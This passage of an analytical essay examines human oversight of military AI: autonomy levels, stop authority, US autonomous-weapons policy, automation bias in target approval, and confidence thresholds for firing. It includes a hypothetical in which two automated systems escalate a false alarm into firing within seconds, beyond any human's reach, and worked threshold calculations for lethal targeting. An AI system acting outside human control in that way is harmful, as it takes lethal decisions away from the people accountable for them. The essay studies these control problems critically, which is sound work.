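The picture is clear enough, but it is hard to see how to build the system it describes. A graded weight can adjust the volume of a sound, but a mortar either fires or doesn't, so at some point the software has to turn the weight into a choice between firing and holding fire. The article doesn't explain how. Annett and Giordano are adding fuzzy logic, which allows for degrees of control between human and machine, but the system would still have to make that choice. They also use S(f) to mean the system's actual behaviour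 in the text but supervisory constraints in a figure.

Encoded intent can also become outdated. If the battalion gives up the crossing, a captain who hears of it will see there is no longer a reason to shell the wood. Software that preserves the commander's original purpose will carry on unless someone changes the setting or has already written a rule for that case.

### Who may stop an action, and when

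Annett and Giordano come closest to answering this in the second part of *Losing the Loop* (2026). They define meaningful human involvement as the ability to understand, allow, challenge or override what a system produces, either "at the point of decision or through upstream design authority". Because either is enough, an officer who can halt a strike meets the definition, and so may an engineer who set the system's limits a year earlier.

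Their five levels of autonomy show how the person's part changes:

| Level | What the system does | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, recommends | Decides directly |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options, predicts, shapes courses of action | Keeps the main authority but relies on the AI |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks and adjusts within set bounds | Watches and can intervene |
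| 4. Conditional | Selects and carries out actions within a defined mission | Designs and authorises beforehand |
| 5. High | Directs its own actions in complex surroundings | Oversees strategy, away from the moment of action |

Sorting belongs at level 1 and advising at level 2, while a system that carries out tasks may be at level 3, 4 or 5. People's ability to stop a particular action declines between levels 3 and 4. A system that acts within fractions of a second is at level 4 or 5 in practice, even if it is labeled level 3 in its manual, because nobody can intervene that fast.

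The same article calls for mandatory human-in-the-loop checkpoints at "defined escalation thresholds", along with understandable outputs and auditable decision logs. A checkpoint could stop an action, but Annett and Giordano don't define the thresholds or say whether the drone operator, the company commander or someone else has the authority to stop the system. They also don't say what happens if nobody answers in time. A missile may get through if the system waits, but if it goes ahead, the checkpoint only tells people what is about to happen.

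The Breaking Defense article relies even less on a human to stop the system. It describes control as a property of the system's architecture "rather than discrete human intervention", and predicts that supervisors will have less influence, and the autonomous response more, as conditions become more dynamic.

The two articles are compatible if the checkpoints cover slow and serious steps, such as the first strike across a border, and encoded rules cover all faster steps. A commander could then call off the mission, but only a rule written earlier could stop an individual shot. This arrangement may be the best anyone can do against incoming missiles. It also gives the advocates of delegation much of what they want, because the commander makes the decisions before the fight.

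It is also unclear who would answer for a mistake. Annett and Giordano extend responsibility from single decisions to the architecture that produces them, but the first part of *Losing the Loop* warns that high autonomy spreads authority among designers, commanders and operators. Suppose an engineer turns the battalion commander's instruction to "keep the launchers away" into a weight of 0.7, and the system then destroys a farmer's truck. Investigators may be able to use the log to trace the shot to that weight, but they would still have to decide whether the engineer or the commander was to blame.

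### A dial for autonomy

SYNTHComm treats autonomy as adjustable, with more human involvement when the risk is high and more freedom for the machine when time is short. Annett and Giordano don't say which should take priority when both conditions apply, as when a missile is approaching a town.

An entry to the Mad Scientist Initiative's Multi-Media Contest turns adjustable autonomy into a game. Hernandez, Sousa Pereira and colleagues, in *The Autonomy Dial*, cast the player as an intelligence analyst with a fictional AI tool called ARTEMIS. The team consists of three University of Notre Dame students and an Air Force officer. Before each of five scenarios, spread over an eight-month deployment, the player sets a dial to one of four positions:

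- Manual, with no AI at all.
- Human-led, where ARTEMIS organises the data and the player analyses it.
- AI-led, where ARTEMIS analyses and recommends and the player approves.
- Full AI, where ARTEMIS handles everything and the player supervises.

The game's stated goals are to maximise output and the commander's approval. Players learn only at the end that a third score, "cognitive readiness", has been changing as they played. The designers want real systems to let operators adjust the level of autonomy, to keep them mentally sharp and to prepare them for when the technology fails.

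This game is a contest entry, not a tested military system. Its designers built in the hidden penalty, so a player's falling score illustrates their theory but isn't evidence that real analysts lose their skills. The temptation is believable, though, because an analyst whose commander rewards output has a reason to turn the dial up, and the damage may not show until the AI stops working.

### What US policy requires of human judgement

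In the first part of *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano overstate what the Pentagon already requires. They write that Directive 3000.09 mandates human involvement in all operational engagements of AI-based systems. The sentence that The Convergence quotes from the directive requires only that weapons allow for "appropriate levels" of human judgement. The misreading is common. *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (Providence, 2024) gives a first-hand account of defence officials repeatedly assuring audiences that policy always keeps a human in the loop, and says that policy has never required this.

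The directive dates from November 2012. According to the Federation of American Scientists, its first version counted a weapon as autonomous if it could choose and attack targets without further human input once a person had switched it on. The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the revision, called it "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

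The directive also requires those who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) adds that the directive's procedures ensure that the weapons work as intended, operate within geographical limits and allow for termination. These requirements don't specify how much judgement is "appropriate". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds that people also disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

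Those rules are from the 2023 version of the directive. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum telling the Pentagon to update it. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the deadline as early September. A week after the memorandum, Gallego asked what would protect troops and allies if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their judgement. He also asked about the risks of using targeting recommendations from AI decision support, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports. A rule about autonomous weapons may not cover software that recommends targets but doesn't engage them, even when a hurried officer approves everything it suggests.

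The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed more specific requirements in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished in June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), autonomous weapons would have to:

- let human operators supervise them and intervene or terminate;
- include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control;
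- give their controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind each target selection.

The draft also bars autonomous systems and AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Elsewhere it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

These rules would cover some of what SYNTHComm leaves open, because someone would have a way to stop the weapon. But if a weapon fires half a second after its warning, nobody may have time to press the stop button, even if it works. Realistic testing is needed to show whether the button is useful in combat. The draft assigns that testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

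## Where the two views part and what the evidence shows

Hardly anyone in this debate wants an officer to approve each shot at an incoming missile. The two sides disagree about how much more machines should do without approval. The disagreement is partly about questions of fact: whether speed wins wars, whether a person can supervise fast software, and whether limits written beforehand still work against an enemy.

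### Does deciding faster win wars?

The blog has published sceptics of hyperwar. In post 134, Collin Meisel and Jonathan Moyer of the University of Denver urged readers to replace futurism inspired by science fiction with forecasting grounded in data. According to *On Hype and Hyperwar*, a summary from their own research centre, the Pardee Center, they drew attention to slower changes, such as demographic and economic shifts among the great powers and in the developing world. Korbel's *On War and Hyperwar* (2024), from the same university, similarly argues that talk of future war is too often full of "quantum artificial intelligence" and robots that build themselves.

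In a long war, economics can outweigh speed. Suppose two armies start with 300 rocket launchers each. The faster army destroys 60 enemy launchers a month and builds 10 of its own, while the slower one destroys 40 and builds 50. The faster army's stock shrinks by 30 a month and runs out after 10 months, while the slower army's shrinks by 10 a month and would last 30 months.

The best reply is that the slower army may not have 10 months. If the faster one can destroy all 300 launchers in the first week, the factories won't matter. Supporters of hyperwar can add that no two armies have yet fought at machine speed, so a forecast based on past wars might fail to predict the change. That is a fair point, but it also means Husain and Allen have no past cases to support their own forecast. TRADOC's intelligence staff took hyperwar seriously in 2017 but doubted that fast engagements would shorten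 a war between equals.

Boyd cared about more than speed. Johnson points out that Boyd gave most weight to orientation, the step in which people use experience, culture and new information to make sense of what they see, and thought it shaped the other three steps. An army that mistakes decoys for launchers gains nothing by completing the loop faster. Johnson also reports that some critics see little use for the loop outside air combat, for instance in managing a nuclear crisis or a civil war.

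Speed does decide some engagements, such as shooting down an incoming missile. The judgement required is also fairly simple, because the radar shows where the missile is heading. Johnson says automation generally helps when good information is combined with precise and fairly predictable judgements, and missile defence often meets both conditions.

Campaign planning is slow and rarely requires machine-speed decisions. A staff that spends three days planning a river crossing would gain almost nothing by cutting the ten minutes the commander takes to decide at the end. If AI cut the three days to one, the army might surprise its enemy, and the commander would still have an hour to read the plan.

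A series of wargames could isolate the effect of decision speed. The organisers would give both sides identical forces, supplies and information, and change only how long one side takes to decide, say 5 minutes or 60. If the quicker side usually won the first day but had no better chance of winning after six simulated months, the case for hyperwar would hold for engagements but not for whole wars. Records from a real war between evenly matched armies would be more convincing, because a wargame's designers decide how much advantage speed gives.

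### Can a person supervise a machine-speed system?

Mark Bailey thinks the more complex kinds of AI are a problem to supervise because nobody can fully explain what they do. He said on The Convergence in 2025 that when someone fits a straight line to data, its slope and intercept mean something. Nobody can interpret the parameters of a neural network, which may number in the billions, in the same way. If people can't explain a system, he argued, they will struggle to ensure that it does what they want, and therefore to control it.

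This also causes problems for military procurement, which assumes that a system will perform predictably in different surroundings. One of Bailey's students has worked on a readiness scale on which an AI system can drop back to an earlier stage when its context changes. Bailey would start with jobs where a mistake does little damage and people learn what the software gets wrong, such as helping analysts get through large amounts of data.

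He also argues on moral grounds that a machine shouldn't decide whether someone dies, because it can't appreciate a person's humanity. Better engineering wouldn't resolve that objection, but it might resolve his worry about control, since commanders already rely on captains whose brains they can't inspect and judge them by their record.

Hill and Gerras, two professors at the Army War College, argue in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* that even software that people could explain might overwhelm them. The title refers to an episode of a television comedy in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. As the belt speeds up, they fall behind and start hiding chocolates in their mouths and clothes. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster.

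Hill and Gerras expect officers who approve targets to do something similar. Suppose an officer can check 10 targets an hour and the software sends 60, leaving 50 waiting after the first hour. The officer might approve them in batches without looking at each one, which in practice puts the officer on the loop even though the rules still place the officer in the loop. The officer might also accept whatever the software recommends, or change the settings without permission so that fewer targets need approval or each one appears with less detail. Any of these clears the backlog, and superiors may conclude that the system works.

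Some of their evidence comes from users of Lavender, software that Israel reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. One user recalled spending 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added value as a human". An intelligence officer described 36,000 more targets waiting. Checking that many would take 200 hours at 20 seconds each, or 6,000 hours at ten minutes each. These individual recollections don't show how often anyone approved a wrong target.

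Hill and Gerras conclude that AI systems able to make lethal decisions without human intervention are probably inevitable. Their Israeli example also allows the opposite conclusion. Israel's own software produced the target list, so its commanders could have slowed the process. A crew under missile attack can't do that, because the enemy sets the pace.

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) looks more closely at American staffs, drawing its findings from two wargame exercises in July 2025. It opens with a story in which a lieutenant colonel has 60 seconds to authorise a strike on what an AI called ARGUS has identified, with 98.7% confidence, as a hostile drone swarm. The paper labels the story as fiction, and it should not be counted as evidence.

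On 18 July, officers on a course for theatre army staffs played a game about US Army Pacific. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI product running OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using it. Once they allowed it, the players immediately asked Donovan for solutions and got a plan that looked sound but ignored limits on resources. They realised this thirty minutes into play, but one of them still deferred to Donovan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the delay in fixing the plan nearly made the team lose the game.

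In the other exercise, on 1 July, Army strategists in training drafted a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so they evidently didn't defer to it on that point. Neither the students nor Donovan brought up Taiwan. The scenario hadn't mentioned it, but the lead facilitator thought they should have addressed it. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as evidence that generative AI can't reason about situations without precedent. One omission is weak evidence for that, especially since the students made it too. GPT-4o is also far behind current models.

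Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential" and don't give the number of players. The Pacific game shows that a trained officer can defer to a plan the team already knows is flawed, but not how often this happens or whether a team without Donovan would have stuck just as firmly to a bad plan of its own.

Deference may also do damage that a single game wouldn't reveal. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that commanders develop intuition through practice, and that automation bias erodes it by replacing judgement with deference. They also warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which people who share the same models stop noticing what those models miss. For example, if two staffs work independently and each misses a decoy 10% of the time, both will miss it only 1% of the time, but if they both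 defer to one model with the same miss rate, both will miss it 10% of the time.

A more reliable model could lead people to check its output less. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, wants the Army to shift its attention from the model's reliability to how well people and AI work as a team. An experiment with 40 similar staffs could measure this. Researchers would give every staff the same AI recommendations, plant an error in one of every ten, and vary the time allowed for each recommendation from five seconds to five minutes. They would count the errors that the staffs caught and the sound recommendations they rejected. If the staffs caught 90% of the errors in five minutes but only 15% in five seconds, people working under the five-second minimum that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes would still approve recommendations, but without exercising much judgement.

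### Can commanders exercise control in advance?

A commander who has no time to intervene during a fight can still set limits beforehand. White proposed thresholds, stress tests and circuit-breakers for this purpose in August 2026. White also points out that weapons that act on predictions are no longer only defensive. Some Ukrainian drones complete their final attack by themselves under heavy jamming.

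To compare the consequences of different thresholds, suppose the software sorts 400 vehicles near the river crossing into four groups of 100, whose vehicles it rates as 99%, 90%, 60% and 10% likely to be launchers. If these invented ratings are accurate, the groups contain 99, 90, 60 and 10 launchers, or 259 in all. The other 141 vehicles are farm trucks.

| Threshold for firing | Launchers hit | Launchers missed | Trucks hit |
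|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 160 | 1 |
| 90% | 189 | 70 | 11 |
| 60% | 249 | 10 | 51 |

Lowering the threshold from 99% to 90% catches 90 more launchers, but also 10 more trucks by mistake. Lowering it again to 60% catches another 60 launchers and another 40 trucks.

The right threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose the commander considers hitting a truck c times as bad as missing a launcher. If a vehicle has a probability p of being a launcher, holding fire has an expected cost of p, and firing has an expected cost of c × (1 − p). Firing is the better choice when:

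p > c / (1 + c)

If hitting a truck is nine times as bad as missing a launcher, the threshold is 90%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold rises to 99%. An air defence crew might consider letting a missile through four times as bad as wasting an interceptor, which makes c 0.25 and the threshold only 20%, though an airliner nearby would change c a great deal. White follows the same logic in advising near-certainty in a murky crisis, where a wrong shot could start a war, and less certainty in fast defensive fighting.

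Correctly identifying a target doesn't settle whether to strike it. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that in British targeting doctrine a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether to carry it out. A lawful strike on a correctly identified target can still split a coalition or lose the cooperation of local people. A confidence score doesn't measure these risks, so somebody has to judge them beforehand for a whole class of targets, or keep those targets out of the system.

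Deception can defeat the threshold. If the enemy sets out 50 decoys that the software rates at 99%, even the strictest threshold in the table allows it to fire at all of them. It then makes 150 engagements to hit 99 launchers, a success rate of 66% instead of the 99% the commander expected. White wants specialist teams to try to fool the software before the enemy does, but they can test only the tricks they think of. A commenter on White's article added that a confidence score reflects training data, labels and assumptions about the enemy that people may have chosen years before the fight.

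Interaction between two opposing systems is harder to test, because each side can examine only its own. White compares the danger to the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when competing trading algorithms erased roughly a trillion dollars in market value within minutes. For example, two countries might each set their system to fire when it estimates a 90% chance of attack. A faulty sensor raises country A's estimate to 60%, and its system readies missile batteries. Country B's system detects this, raises its own estimate to 80% and switches on targeting radars. A's system detects the radars, raises its estimate to 92% and fires. If each step takes two seconds, the false alarm starts a war within six seconds, even though both thresholds looked cautious.

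White's safeguard is to make restraint the automatic response to uncertainty, in which case A's batteries would have stayed as they were. Circuit-breakers could help too, but a commander's would stop only one side, whereas a stock exchange can halt trading for everyone. Johnson raises a further difficulty, drawn from the sociologist Charles Perrow. A system whose parts react to each other very quickly needs a fast response from the centre, but problems in a complex system are better worked out by people close to them. Opposing networks of military AI would probably be both fast and complex.

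White also wants staffs to reconstruct the reasoning behind machine-made plans by hand at random intervals, which would keep them in practice. But if Bailey is right about neural networks, staffs could check only whether the data support a plan, not how the software arrived at it.

Trials against an independent team playing the enemy, free to jam, hide and set out decoys as it chose, would show whether commanders can keep control by setting limits in advance. A commander who sets a 90% threshold expects at most 10% of engagements to be wrong. If the error rate stayed below 10% in the trials, the limit would have held, but a rate of 35% would show that the threshold gave the commander little control. Another trial could connect systems built by separate teams, feed one of them a false alarm and count how often the episode ended without any system firing.

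### AI targeting in the 2026 Iran war

Summers writes that the Maven Smart System, running Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets in the war with Iran, in addition to the data-sifting that US Central Command has confirmed. Defense One reports that Claude doesn't directly recommend targets, but both accounts could be true, because other parts of Maven could recommend them.

These accounts give good reason to think that software influenced which targets people looked at. They don't establish how long anyone looked at a target or how often people rejected one. Central Command's assurance that people made every final decision is about who approved the strikes, and the Lavender user who spent 20 seconds on each target could have given the same assurance.

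At a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). AI is playing a larger part in identifying and recommending targets, which leaves less time to intervene. The witnesses described a risk and made no finding about any particular strike. Summers shares the concern and thinks Western militaries can't maintain their present form of oversight at machine speed. He wants allied governments to redesign it and agree which judgements should remain human before they fully integrate these systems.

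Oliverio's article links to earlier coverage of a deadly strike on a school in Iran, which had raised doubts about the Pentagon's push for AI targeting. The strike is documented, but showing that AI contributed to it would take further evidence. The cause might have been an outdated map that any analyst would have used, software that ranked the building too high, or a mistake by someone who used no AI. If the cause was an outdated map, a longer review would have helped only if the reviewer had used the time to check the map.

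Investigators could distinguish between these explanations using ordinary records of who or what first proposed the target, the date of the imagery, any score the software gave, how long the reviewer had the target open and whether the reviewer could see conflicting information. With such records for the whole campaign, they could compare quick approvals with slow ones for similar targets. Commanders would have good reason to delegate more of the quick approvals if these led to no more mistakes than slow ones, and to slow down if mistakes became more common as review times fell.
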